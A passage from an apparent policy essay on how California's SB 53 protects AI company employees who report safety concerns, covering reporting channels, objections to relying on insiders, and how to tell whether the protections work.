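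None of this would stop the training run. SB 53 gives the attorney general no power to forbid a legal one, so the state would have to persuade a judge that the run was a public nuisance or that the company had misled people about it. The report would be most useful for deciding which documents to demand. It might also make the company's directors more careful, because they could not later claim they hadn't been warned.

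A researcher who reports a concern to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is less clearly protected than one who tells a manager. The committee's members are directors of the Foundation, not employees of the company, and SB 53 does not list directors among the people an employee may report to. A court might well decide that the committee has authority over the researcher, since it can halt a release. OpenAI could remove the doubt by promising in writing never to punish anyone for contacting the committee.

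The three researchers OpenAI fired would face similar difficulties if they sued under SB 53. Their jobs were probably covered, but the law does not protect conversations with someone at Redwood Research. They would have a better case if they could show that OpenAI really fired them for what they told its own executives about monitoring. OpenAI would respond by citing the Signal messages and the opened email.

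### Objections to relying on insiders

Companies worry that protected employees will leak secrets. A description of a new training method could help a competitor or a foreign government, and details of a security flaw could help criminals. According to the researchers, publicity from the leak to The Information also hurt safety work. But SB 53 does not protect leaks to the press, and an attorney general's office already handles trade secrets in other investigations. Legislators could make confidential reports safer by extending a federal law on trade secrets. It protects people who confidentially tell officials about a suspected violation of law, but not those who report a danger that breaks no law.

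Outside safety groups often understand a technical warning better than a state lawyer would, but they have no public duty to keep it secret. An attorney general could hire some of their experts under a confidentiality agreement, so that a company employee could report to the state and still reach someone who understood the evidence.

Rivals may also use insiders for their own ends. When former employees criticised OpenAI's restructuring in April 2025, the company pointed out that some of them now worked at Anthropic. The coalition replied that none of the former employees who had signed its letter did. California's attorney general was wary of a rival's motives when Musk asked him to join a lawsuit against OpenAI. According to PYMNTS, the attorney general's office declined, saying that Musk had not shown how the suit served the public and that it was concerned he wanted OpenAI's charitable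 assets for himself.

The office still continued its own review of OpenAI, which is a sensible way to deal with a witness who has a stake in the outcome. A rival's employee can hand over a genuine document, and officials can check it without trusting the employee's motives. Officials should ask informants about their jobs and shareholdings. They should also remember that most insiders own stock in the company they criticise and usually lose money if people believe them.

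Former employees may know too little about the company as it is now. Hedley left OpenAI in 2018, before it had a for-profit arm, and Christiano left more than a year before ChatGPT was released. Someone who worked there in 2018 is still a good witness to what OpenAI promised when it wrote its charter, and the open letter mostly used former employees in this way. Outdated knowledge is a much bigger problem for questions about a model that is in training today.

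People who left a company recently know more. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reports that David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in autumn 2026 and wrote in The Atlantic that the company "has thrived by trial and error". In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in protest at what he considered irresponsible development, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026). People who resign can speak more freely, but their knowledge soon goes out of date and their employer loses someone who took the risk seriously. The law should therefore give priority to people who want to report a danger and keep their jobs.

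### What would show that the protections work

The best evidence would be a warning that reached the state before an accident. A current employee would report a specific danger, the attorney general would within days demand the relevant documents, and the company would fix the problem. A year later the employee would still work there, with normal pay and responsibilities. The public might never hear about it, since everyone involved would have reasons to keep it quiet.

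From 2027, SB 53 requires California's attorney general to publish a yearly report with anonymous, combined information about the warnings that employees have sent. A total of zero could mean that the companies are safe, that their internal channels work or that staff are afraid to report concerns. Regular anonymous surveys of safety staff would help distinguish these explanations, especially if they included questions about whether staff knew their rights and had ever kept a concern to themselves.

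It would also help to know what happened to people after they reported something. If they left or lost their jobs much more often than colleagues in similar roles, the protections would be failing even if no one had sued. An early test for OpenAI is whether it publishes rules for talking to outside experts, and whether its safety researchers still talk to those experts after reading the rules.
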